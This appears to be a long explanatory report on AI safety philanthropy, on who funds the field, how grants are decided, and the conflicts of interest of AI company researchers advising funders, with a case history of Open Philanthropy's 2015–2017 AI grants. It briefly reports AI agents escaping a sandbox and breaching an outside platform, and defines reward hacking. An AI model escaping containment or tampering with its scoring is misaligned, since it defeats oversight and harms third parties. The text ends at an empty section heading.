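# AI Company Researchers as Advisers to AI Safety Funders

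## AI safety funders and the experts they consult

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems come to pursue goals nobody gave them. Much of it happens at universities and small nonprofits that have no product to sell, so it depends on outside funding, mostly from a handful of foundations and wealthy donors.

These funders employ few people, and the research is technical and changes quickly, so they ask specialists for advice. Many of the best-informed specialists work for developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A researcher at one of these companies may know things that nobody outside can know, but may also own shares in the company, hope for promotion there, and have friends among its staff. A funder who wants that knowledge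 has to get it from people who may have these interests.

### Who pays

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. AI is one of about a dozen causes it supports. Alexander Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it gave over $1 billion in total in 2025. Its grants for technical AI safety, the part of the field that works directly on models, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

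The best overall map of the field is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest for people who seek or give money. Its mid-2026 edition has these sums for AI safety:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Donors whom Longview advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |
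| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

Many of these numbers are guesses. The Longview forecast, for instance, is a half-year total doubled, and Coefficient's 2025 figure counts only the grants it made public. Some money is also counted twice, because funders give through one another. The proportions are still clear enough, with Coefficient accounting for about three quarters of the 2025 column and a little over half of the 2026 column.

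The $1 billion figure for Coefficient may be too high. It matches what Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams, expected in May, when he wrote of "in the neighborhood of $1 billion" in AI grants from Good Ventures alone (*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, 2026). But in September Berger expected Coefficient to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, with about half going to global health charities (TNW, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026). The other half would have to cover biosecurity, farm animals, housing and economic growth as well as AI, so unless the total has grown since, the AI figure is too high.

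Among the smaller funders, the Long-Term Future Fund mattered out of proportion to its budget because it often gave unknown people their first grant. It has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The fund is now closing. About $2.8 million of its remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

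Governments also fund AI safety, on a smaller scale. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme with about £15 million. Its partners included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

Developers also fund outside research directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced a $10 million AI Safety Fund. In August 2026, the developer Thinking Machines offered outside researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation plans to give far more, at least $1 billion in 2026 across all causes, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs its AI resilience team. Anthropic's founders and staff have promised large gifts of their own shares.

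### How a grant gets decided

Suppose a small nonprofit wants money to study probes, tools that read a model's internal activity for signs that it is about to do something harmful. At Coefficient, outside experts influence the project's chances of funding before the nonprofit starts writing its proposal.

Experts influence AI safety funding by advising on calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas, which its staff had chosen "in consultation with our technical advisors". Stars marked the favourites, and daggers marked topics that would face a high bar, such as wholly new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. Monitoring a model's activity with probes was listed with neither mark. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice for trainee grantmakers, whoever drafts a section of a call usually reads a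 great deal of literature and gathers opinions from many outsiders. An expert who persuades a funder to leave out a topic at this stage affects every applicant who would have proposed it, though those applicants won't know.

The nonprofit then sends a 300-word expression of interest. Under the 2025 call, staff aimed to reply within two weeks and to ask for a research plan and budget if they liked the idea. For a small grant, these documents and a short video call were usually enough, and a decision was due about two months after the full proposal.

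Where there is no call, the process starts with a grant investigator, the staff member who examines the case and recommends a decision. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* has five stages:

1. The investigator talks to a possible grantee and writes a short note for senior colleagues.
2. If they agree, the investigator looks into the plan, the obstacles and the budget. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time.
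3. The investigator sends a longer write-up to a manager and senior leadership, who decide with the investigator, often within a week or two.
4. A legally separate body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, does its own checks and pays.
5. The investigator checks on progress, commonly every six months.

The decision is effectively made at the third stage, since more than 99.5% of the grants that pass it eventually receive their money. The second stage is the most natural time to seek outside opinion. For example, an investigator who doubts whether probes will work on larger models can ask someone who has tried. Internal guidance at Open Philanthropy prompted staff to ask "Who is best placed to assess the need?" that a project would fill. But Coefficient's account of the five stages includes no compulsory outside review, so the investigator seems free to choose whom to ask and how much of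 the answer to pass on. The approvers then see the expert's opinion only as a few lines in the investigator's write-up, if they see it at all.

Increasingly, Coefficient's staff also decide what the field lacks, look for a founder and help set up the organisation. Muehlhauser says his team has shifted toward this kind of work, which takes far more staff time per dollar. For this work, staff ask experts broader questions, such as what is missing and who could run it, and the answers depend heavily on whom the experts know.

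Other funders give outsiders more formal power. At the Cooperative AI Foundation, external and internal reviewers choose which short proposals go forward, according to its *Research Grants 2025*. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that distributes a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy, has considered only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, according to its *Grantmaking* page.

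The Survival and Flourishing Fund goes further by appointing recommenders, who judge applications for a single round and direct part of the money. Lightcone Commons, a new platform that also uses this method (the S-process), calls them evaluators. Each evaluator ranks the projects, and each donor decides which evaluators to follow and in what proportion. To the extent that a donor defers to an evaluator, the evaluator decides where that donor's money goes. Donors who want the same project split its cost in proportion to what they are giving that round. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that donors allocate on their advice, and may recommend organisations that never applied.

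The Long-Term Future Fund similarly had its grants judged by managers who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations, and only a minority of it on grants. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's outgoing head says this was because people who make grants full time have little contact with technical work and rarely come to understand any one area deeply.

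### Judging risks and judging projects

Funders ask experts about the size of a risk, such as how likely AI systems are to escape human control or how soon they will be able to do most AI research themselves. The answers help funders set the size of their budget and divide it between fields. Funders also ask experts whether particular projects are good, and use those answers to choose grant recipients.

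Company researchers have an advantage in assessing both risks and projects. They have evidence about risk because they see models before release, know what went wrong in training, and know roughly what the next model will be able to do. That evidence is far from enough to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on how governments, rival companies and the public behave, and machine learning engineers have no special insight into those. Their advantage on projects is more practical. Someone who has trained probes on a very large model can tell an investigator that a nonprofit's method breaks down at that scale, or that a team inside the company finished the same study last spring.

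A company researcher's interests also differ between questions about risk and questions about projects. On risk, the employer's whole business is at stake, but it is not obvious which way that would bias the researcher's estimate. A low estimate helps keep regulators away, while a high one makes the product sound powerful and can support rules that a rich company can afford and a small competitor can't. On projects, the interest varies by proposal. The researcher has little to gain from a wrong answer about whether a probing method is sound, unless the applicant is a friend or a rival. But if the proposal is for a public scorecard that grades AI companies on safety, which is on Muehlhauser's list of projects that somebody ought to start, the researcher would be helping to decide whether his or her employer gets graded.

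Some errors also take longer to discover than others. A funder can check after a year or two whether an adviser was right about a project. Forecasts of AI progress are also tested to some extent. Berger admits in his letter that people who expected rapid progress have predicted better than he did, and says that Coefficient's leaders now focus more on the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive soon. Estimates of catastrophic risk are almost never tested in this way, so a slant in them could go unnoticed for years.

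In practice, company researchers' forecasts shape arguments about what funders should do. Muehlhauser opens his appeal for more grantmakers by noting that many employees of the leading companies expect AI to take over AI research entirely within a year or two, and he uses this forecast to argue that funders should hire faster and spend sooner.

### Why developers hold so much of the expertise

Funders consult AI company researchers mainly because of their access. Only a developer's staff, and the people they let in, can study an unreleased model or the full records of an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The outside analysts were Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient, and two researchers from the evaluator METR. TNW reported that they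 spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Philanthropy had paid for some of the expertise, but the analysts needed OpenAI's permission to see the evidence, which was on its premises.

Pay is another obstacle to hiring experts. Berger writes that some of the people Coefficient tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company, and consider that work about as useful as making grants. Coefficient will not match those offers. It also lost several of its longest-serving AI strategists in 2025, and a funder with fewer experts of its own has to rely more on outside ones. Berger calls rebuilding a research team "a potential priority".

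The funders have helped to staff the companies. Coefficient was an early backer of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers that began with five fellows and now takes around 100 in each cohort. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. Berger says they make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies, so a grantmaker who asks a company for advice may well be talking to a former grantee.

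### Conflicts of interest and schools of thought

A conflict of interest is a private interest that could improperly influence a professional judgement, or appear to. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* defines it for the foundation's staff as "an actual or perceived conflict" between private interests and official duties. The term describes a person's situation and implies no misconduct. Someone with a serious conflict may give excellent advice, but the funder can't easily tell whether the advice is sound.

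Financial interests are the most familiar. They include salary, consulting fees and above all equity, the shares or share options that often make up a large part of a company researcher's pay. Professional interests include promotion, future jobs, loyalty to an employer, and the reputation of a method someone has built a career on. Personal interests come from family, romantic partners and close friends, and are hard to avoid in a field this small. When the Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure, it noted that Lightcone would waive its fees on the fund's money so that nobody could suspect a conflict. One reader replied that fees were the lesser problem, since many recipients would be friends and former colleagues of the people choosing them.

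An adviser's preferences can also come from a sincerely held view rather than a financial interest. Some researchers believe that safety work is only worth much when done on the most capable models. A person may have held this belief for years, joined a developer because of it, and then advised funders against projects that use small models. In that case, the salary did not produce the opinion. A useful test is whether people with nothing to gain hold the same view for the same reasons, and some academics do hold this one. Funders' own staff can also introduce a bias without any financial interest. Open Philanthropy said that its 21 research areas were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with".

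The distinction matters because disclosure or withdrawal from the decision deals with a conflict of interest but not with a shared outlook, for which a funder needs advisers who think differently. This outlook is found at both companies and funders. Coefficient's founders and early staff were sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, and many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to it, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). When a grantmaker and a company researcher from this background agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may have learned the view from the same people.

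The two problems can also affect the same person. A belief can lead someone to join a company, and several years of pay and friendships there can make that belief harder to give up. By then, even the researcher may not know how much of the belief is due to the evidence.

### The two starting positions

Some people in this debate argue that outsiders know too little to advise funders well. They say a professor or an independent analyst judges AI from published papers and released products, which lag behind what the companies have seen. Such an adviser, they argue, will recommend work on problems that the companies have solved or that no longer arise in current models, and will misjudge how much time is left. They conclude that a funder who avoids company researchers for the sake of appearances will waste money on advice that is free of conflicts of interest but wrong.

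Others focus on the interests of insiders. ARM Fund, a small fund for reducing AI risk, argues in *The case for independent AI safety funding* that companies may play down catastrophic risks or overrate their ability to control them, and will prefer remedies that suit their finances. It adds that companies favour research they are already good at and neglect other kinds, some of which they later adopt from nonprofits and universities. It also argues that outside researchers may find it easier to disagree with the prevailing view inside the companies, or to point out that a company is acting irresponsibly.

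## Company researchers in one funder's first AI grants, 2013 to 2017

Open Philanthropy's first AI grants are a good test of these positions because the foundation explained its decisions at length. Few funders have written as much about their grants, and Open Philanthropy itself later stopped doing so. Its staff named their technical advisers, described what the advisers had done, and once disclosed which people were housemates.

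Most of the decisions went through Holden Karnofsky, the executive director. He had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, which set up Open Philanthropy together with Good Ventures. By his own account, the foundation had deliberately given a few key people, himself included, major weight in choosing causes and grants, so it mattered a great deal whom he listened to. On AI he listened mainly to four people, whose employers changed quickly:

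| Adviser | 2015 report on AI risk | 2016 review of MIRI | 2017 grant to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Baidu | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | UC Berkeley | OpenAI |
| Chris Olah | – | Google Brain | Google Brain |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford | Stanford | Stanford |

Google Brain was Google's deep learning group, and Amodei also worked there for part of 2016. All four were early in their careers. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic.

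### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky first heard in 2007 that advanced AI might be dangerous, mostly from people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that then had another name. He recalls in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* that he felt unqualified to judge the argument, so he looked at who endorsed it and found hardly anyone with relevant expertise. He concluded that the experts probably had strong objections they weren't bothering to state, and in 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI along these lines.

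In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and made friends who worked in AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues had no strong unstated objections, and that most were uninterested in the subject or avoided it for fear of looking unserious. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, these friends told him that many of its points were new to people in the field.

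Outsiders can read what a profession publishes but have trouble finding out what its members have never thought about. This kind of inside knowledge has nothing to do with unreleased models. Karnofsky also had other evidence. He found the published criticisms of Bostrom's book weak. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, agreed that there was a problem, and a conference in early 2015 further persuaded Karnofsky. He might well have changed his mind without his friends, though probably later.

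Karnofsky also concluded more broadly that no academic field could claim to be the main source of expertise on AI risk. This made his choice of advisers harder to check. A funder who wants to know about malaria can ask malaria researchers, and critics can object if it asks someone else. Karnofsky had no such group to ask, so he relied on people whose judgement he trusted, several of whom he had met through effective altruism.

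### The 2015 report

In August 2015, Karnofsky's organisation published its first overview of the subject, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a "shallow" investigation meant to help staff decide whether to look further. The copy on Open Philanthropy's site, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists "many informal conversations" with Amodei, then a research scientist at Baidu's Silicon Valley AI lab, and with Steinhardt, then a doctoral student. It also lists interviews in early 2014 with professors Russell, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State.

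GiveWell's footnotes make it possible to trace which claims came from Amodei:

| Claim | Source given | Who approved the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Governments could use machine learning to analyse mass surveillance data | Amodei | Amodei |
| Misuse of AI by states may matter as much as losing control of AI, and has had less analysis | Amodei | Amodei |
| The signatories of a 2015 open letter on AI have strong credentials | Amodei and the staff's own knowledge | Nobody named |
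| Five research areas look promising, including systems that know when they may be wrong | Amodei, Steinhardt and an essay by Steinhardt | Both advisers |
| Work done now could leave the world better prepared, even if advanced AI is decades away | Amodei | Nobody named |
| Research on long-term risks overlaps with research on nearer problems | Amodei and Steinhardt | Both advisers |

The report's central argument was that people might lose control of a very capable AI system with badly chosen goals. GiveWell relied on Bostrom, Russell, the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steinhardt's essay for this argument, not on Amodei. Amodei's main contribution was to widen the report to include surveillance and military power.

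It is hard to see what Baidu, his employer, would have gained from Amodei's advice to the funder. A warning about governments using AI for surveillance did not help a large Chinese internet company. The advice also went against the stated view of Baidu's chief scientist, Andrew Ng, who had said publicly that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil, just as he did not work on overpopulation on Mars.

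A reader could check the professors' contributions more easily than Amodei's, because GiveWell published notes of all three interviews with professors, whereas the footnotes on Amodei's claims cite only conversations. The foundation did publish notes of some talks with other advisers, such as *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) and *Jacob Steinhardt, Graduate Student in Artificial Intelligence, Stanford University* (2015), the latter on computer security. Amodei's approval of a paragraph means that GiveWell reported him correctly, but not necessarily that he was right.

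GiveWell wrote that it would be premature to campaign for regulation of AI, a claim in which companies had an obvious interest. It gave its own reasons and did not attribute the claim to any adviser. The advisers may have encouraged this view, or GiveWell's staff may have held it before meeting any of them.

That year, Open Philanthropy also put $1,186,000 into a call for research proposals run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had $10 million from Elon Musk for the purpose. A panel of experts chose the winners. Karnofsky later wrote that his foundation would not have taken part if its nontechnical staff had needed to choose them, because AI researchers were best placed to judge which problems were tractable and whose work was impressive.

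### A forecast by three friends

The advisers' influence is clearest in Karnofsky's forecast of at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, published in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He needed the estimate to explain why AI should become one of the foundation's top priorities.

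Among surveys of AI researchers, the one he found most useful pointed to a similar number. But he suspected that the respondents had answered without much thought, and he gave more weight to long discussions with Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt. Over several months, the three had been listing "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do but AI systems could not yet do. They then discussed how researchers might solve each one. Three more early-career researchers, from universities and companies, joined them.

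The list was not especially long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. The combined views of the people working on it suggested a probability of at least 10%.

Karnofsky acknowledged the weaknesses of this method. He called the three advisers "close friends", noted that they were junior and unrepresentative, and named their employers (Google Brain for Amodei and Olah). He admitted that outsiders had little reason to be convinced, since they could not form the same relationships with the advisers.

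He also said he could have assigned "a much lower probability" if the advisers had found more problems of more varied kinds, or had given different odds. Few if any funders have come closer to saying what they would have done on different advice. He added that without the forecast, AI would probably still have been one of the foundation's causes, but with a lower priority. So the three friends probably affected how much money and staff time went to AI, but probably not whether it received any.

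The same month, Karnofsky worried in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* that he was in an "echo chamber" made up of his closest advisers and the effective altruism community. To check, his staff asked 35 AI researchers outside their circle for a conversation, making an effort to reach sceptics. Of the 25 who agreed, about three quarters were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies.

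Most of the 25 seemed broadly supportive, and he became slightly more confident. But most had spent little time on the subject, and a few prominent people whom he expected to be very sceptical declined to talk. Short conversations like these could show that his view wasn't absurd, but could do little to test a forecast that had taken his advisers months.

The forecast has held up so far, judging by Berger's concession to those who expected rapid progress. Karnofsky said he somewhat discounted the views of people who work on deep learning because they may be too enthusiastic about it. In this case, a funder who discounted those views heavily would have done worse.

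### The 2016 review of MIRI

By 2016, MIRI was doing highly theoretical research, called Agent Foundations, on how to design AI systems that reason reliably. The work didn't fit well into any academic field and few people were qualified to judge it, so Open Philanthropy set up an unusually thorough review.

MIRI submitted five papers or results that it considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. The other was about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, both to see what another hire might contribute and because Christiano might have collaborated on older papers. It kept him as an adviser and dealt with the possible conflict of interest by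 changing which work he had to judge.

The review then went as follows:

1. Two of the four technical advisers reviewed each of the four written papers.
2. Eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, also reviewed these papers.
3. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the foundation's programme officer for AI, heard a presentation of the remaining result, called logical induction, and reviewed it. MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential, so no outside reviewer saw it.
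4. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda as a whole.
5. Karnofsky, Dewey, the grant investigator Nick Beckstead and the technical advisers discussed it all for a day.

Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether solving the research problems MIRI was working on would do much to reduce the risk from AI, and how much progress MIRI had made on them. The technical advisers assessed both questions. The outside reviewers' reports were used only for the second, and Open Philanthropy does not mention the reviewers among the people at the final meeting.

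The two groups largely agreed about progress. They found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one reviewer praised a paper on proof software and opinions differed on another paper. The advisers' discussion gave the foundation the impression that a bright graduate student working without supervision might produce about as much in one to three years. University reviewers were also unimpressed, so the interests of Google or OpenAI are unlikely to explain this part of the verdict.

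The advisers' judgement of relevance had no such outside check. They generally doubted that MIRI's research problems were crucial, and they agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. The advisers had also helped Karnofsky assign that scenario a probability of at least 10%, so one small group had supplied both the forecast and the judgement of which research would matter if it came true.

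Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that they could have made a case for any sum between zero and $1.5 million a year. They chose to make a grant because they were unsure of their own assessment, wanted a variety of approaches in the field, and thought MIRI deserved credit for explaining the problem early. They also wanted to compensate MIRI for the time its staff spent on the review.

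The foundation also guessed that safety researchers would often have more impact at places like the top AI companies than at MIRI, mainly because staff and advisers shared an intuition that safety research works best when "closely coupled with cutting-edge capabilities research". It counted MIRI's lack of hands-on experience with machine learning as a weakness for a similar reason.

The foundation offered no evidence for this intuition and had not asked its outside reviewers about it. The intuition was convenient for Amodei and Olah, since it favoured the kind of place where they worked. But Christiano and Steinhardt were still at universities, and the foundation didn't say which advisers held it. Amodei may also have joined OpenAI because he already believed it.

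The advisers who worked at companies can be compared with those who didn't in only one respect, because the foundation published its advisers' reviews without names, and only three of the four agreed to have theirs published. Christiano, then at Berkeley, tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI. He had also thought about the subject the longest, and the foundation suggested that he might understand it better.

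### MIRI's reply and the advisers' own agenda

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, called the reviewers' criticisms reasonable and said that he either agreed with them or would need a longer conversation to settle the matter (MIRI 2016). He pointed out that two of the papers they had marked down had led directly to logical induction, which MIRI considered much more important. He had also predicted, without much confidence, that reviewers would be unimpressed unless they had more time to discuss the work with MIRI. If he was right, they would have reacted the same way whether or not the work was good. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the problem but saw no better method.

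In the comments on MIRI's fundraising post that autumn, one critic doubted that any research could be so hard to explain that experts in the area would miss its value. He bet $1,000 at even odds that the foundation's next review would be no more favourable. MIRI replied that the foundation had left out the one submission written mainly for an academic audience. It also described a deeper disagreement. MIRI doubted that anyone could make advanced AI safe with methods like present-day machine learning, and most of the advisers were machine learning researchers.

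Soares did not complain about where the advisers worked, though he might have had a better case for objecting to what they had written. In June 2016, all four advisers published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with John Schulman of OpenAI and Dan Mané of Google Brain. The paper proposed safety problems that researchers could study in ordinary machine learning systems. One is reward hacking, in which a system trained to earn a high score tampers with the scoring instead of doing the task.

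Karnofsky had already described the plan behind this kind of work, which was for the foundation to start with close contacts, work out which technical problems mattered most, and then offer substantial money for research on them. He added a link to "Concrete Problems" to his published case for funding AI safety. When the MIRI grant was announced, Soares noted that the foundation wanted to fund work related to the paper.

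In the same year, the same four people judged whether MIRI's research agenda was relevant and published an alternative that the funder wanted to support. They may have been right about both agendas, and "Concrete Problems" became one of the best-known papers in the field. But they had a professional interest in how MIRI's agenda was judged, and that interest had little to do with their employers. Christiano and Steinhardt had it too, as would any professor asked to assess a rival approach. A funder that excluded company researchers and kept the academic experts would still have had this problem.

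### The 2017 MIRI grant

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the first grant and not far below the sum the foundation had earlier decided not to give. The foundation now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

The main reason for the large grant to MIRI was one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. The foundation had not previously found anyone comparable who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's work. It had also made more AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. On balance, the technical advisers' opinions still left it sceptical that the research was valuable, but it now thought there was a real chance that the work would prove extremely valuable,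 and that this was enough to justify the grant.

The advisers therefore had no veto, and one outside reviewer changed the foundation's mind despite their doubts. They still had some influence over whose opinion counted, because one of the reviewer's listed qualifications was that at least one close adviser rated him or her as outstanding. The foundation did not name the reviewer or the reviewer's employer, so the reviewer might have been an academic or another company researcher.

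Logical induction was also the only result that no outside reviewer had seen in 2016. MIRI's request for confidentiality may have hurt it as much that year as the advisers' preferences did. The critic lost his bet, and his $1,000 went to MIRI.

### $30 million for OpenAI

In March 2017, between its two MIRI grants, Open Philanthropy granted $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old (*OpenAI — General Support*, 2017). The foundation's largest previous AI grant was $5.5 million for Russell's new research centre at Berkeley, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

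The foundation said the main benefit would come from this partnership and only secondarily from what OpenAI did with the money. It expected companies close to building transformative AI to shape how safety research developed and how seriously other people took it. If such AI came within 20 years, OpenAI might have far more influence than any organisation that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for more alignment research and policy analysis. Because nobody could predict the next ten years, the foundation preferred to be in a position to respond to events rather than bet on one line of research.

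The foundation wanted to partner with a company that was openly working towards transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". Two of those advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI.

That sentence is about which companies qualified, not whether the advisers recommended the grant. Most well-informed people in 2017 would have put both companies on the shortlist, but the choice between them was less obvious. OpenAI had approached the foundation about money for safety research, and the foundation had responded with the larger proposal. The foundation also felt that OpenAI's leaders shared its values. It consulted its technical advisers, other AI companies and safety organisations during the process, but did not say what the advisers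 told it or whether Amodei and Christiano were among them.

At the bottom of the page, the foundation disclosed that Amodei and Christiano "live in the same house as Holden", and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. It did not mention that anyone had withdrawn from the decision. Someone may have done so without the foundation recording it, but a funder that disclosed these relationships would probably have mentioned a recusal too. The foundation also did not name the grant investigator, who worked for an organisation that Karnofsky ran.

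### Criticism and defence of the OpenAI grant

Hoffman, an early critic, argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the foundation had misjudged what it was giving OpenAI in exchange for the seat. He noted that $30 million was only about 3% of the money OpenAI expected to have. He inferred that OpenAI must have wanted something else as well, most obviously the foundation's endorsement of it as a safety project.

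Later critics added that the money helped OpenAI build more powerful systems sooner, and that the association encouraged people who cared about safety to work there. They also said that the board seat achieved little. Karnofsky gave it up in 2021, after his wife and her brother had co-founded Anthropic. The board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days. Some critics objected mainly to the personal ties, and argued that a funder should avoid even the appearance of impropriety, so that nobody has to judge case by case whether a grant was sound.

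Defenders reply that the grant was meant to buy influence over OpenAI and should be judged on that. The board did remove Altman, and for a few days it looked as if he might not return. This defense answers part of the criticism, but the foundation had also written that general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial in itself.

The most detailed defence comes from a commenter in the online discussion *what happened to the openphil openai board seat*, who had reviewed communications from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky. The commenter saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. More likely, its first donors would have given more, or it would have run short of money sooner and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit company. The commenter also said that Altman had not been selling a board seat and would have been happy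 to go ahead without the foundation. On the board, Karnofsky pressed the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but the commenter conceded that such influence is very hard to establish.

Another participant objected that AI research is a gamble, like drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw in the hope of a rare winner. On that view, an extra $30 million raises the chance of a breakthrough even if the company would have survived without it. The size of the increase depends on how much other money was available, and OpenAI's founding donors had promised up to $1 billion.

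The defence is persuasive on whether OpenAI would have existed. It is weaker on the conflict of interest, because it relies partly on the recollections of the person whose judgement is in question and doesn't address whether a funder without these ties would have made the same grant.

The foundation might have made the grant even without these friendships, since the argument for gaining influence over a leading AI company does not depend on knowing anyone who works there, and Karnofsky was already convinced that AI mattered. But the foundation listed the "informal relationships" between the two staffs as an advantage because they would make communication easier, so the friendships were part of the case for the grant as well as a reason to doubt it. If Amodei and Christiano had worked elsewhere, the partnership would have looked less attractive, and the foundation might have offered less money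 or funded only the safety research that OpenAI had first asked about. The foundation wrote that explaining its full thinking on the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult", so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $30 million was due to its advisers.

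## How company researchers take part in grant decisions today

Funders now spend far more on AI safety than Open Philanthropy did in 2016, and outsiders seldom learn whom they consult. Company researchers can influence grants in six main roles:

| Role | Who asks, and for what | What the researcher sees | Is the opinion binding? | Do outsiders learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A funder wants a proposal judged | The proposal | No, but bad marks can end an application | Rarely by name |
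| Informal referee | A grantmaker or applicant wants an opinion of a person or idea | Often just a summary | No | Only if somebody quotes it |
| Part-time fund manager | A fund wants decisions | The application and the applicant's answers | Largely | The name, but seldom the vote |
| Holder of a delegated budget | A donor wants good projects found and paid for | Whatever the researcher finds | Almost entirely | Yes, on Manifund |
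| Author of a list of research directions | Often nobody | No applications | No, unless a funder adopts the list | The list, but not how it came about |
| Mentor | A training programme wants trainees chosen | Applications and sample work | Usually | The name, but not the reasons |

### Reviewers and referees

Reviewers may see ideas that applicants haven't published, but funders rarely reveal who the reviewers are. There is no clear public case from 2025 or 2026 of a named company researcher reviewing a particular AI safety proposal. The UK AI Security Institute was fairly open about one of its smaller programmes, in which more than 150 external reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. It named the chair of the panel that assessed those 82, Siân John of the security company NCC Group. But the external reviewers had already rejected almost three quarters of the applications, and outsiders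 would need to know where those reviewers worked to tell whether company interests played any part.

Informal referees are even harder to trace, except when applicants quote them. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how the world should prepare for superintelligent AI, raised money in February 2026 with a public application that included several testimonials. One came from Joe Carlsmith, whom Forethought described as formerly a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy and now at Anthropic. He considered Forethought the best institution of its kind and "well worth funding". Readers could take his employer into account, but applicants naturally quote only favorable referees.

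Referees whom grantmakers consult privately are more useful to them but less visible to outsiders. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, gave $40,000 to one speculative research team after asking several people he trusted, all of whom were positive. He explained this in Manifund's public grant ledger, *Where regrantors give*, but did not name the people. Joel Becker, then or previously at the evaluator METR, gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new safety group in Sydney. He wrote that his colleagues had influenced him heavily, and he named one of them.

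Such conversations may matter more when grantmakers are in a hurry. Coefficient Giving reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it was making bigger grants and had shortened its investigations. A grantmaker with less time for each case may rely more on a quick call to a trusted contact, or may consult fewer people.

### Part-time fund managers

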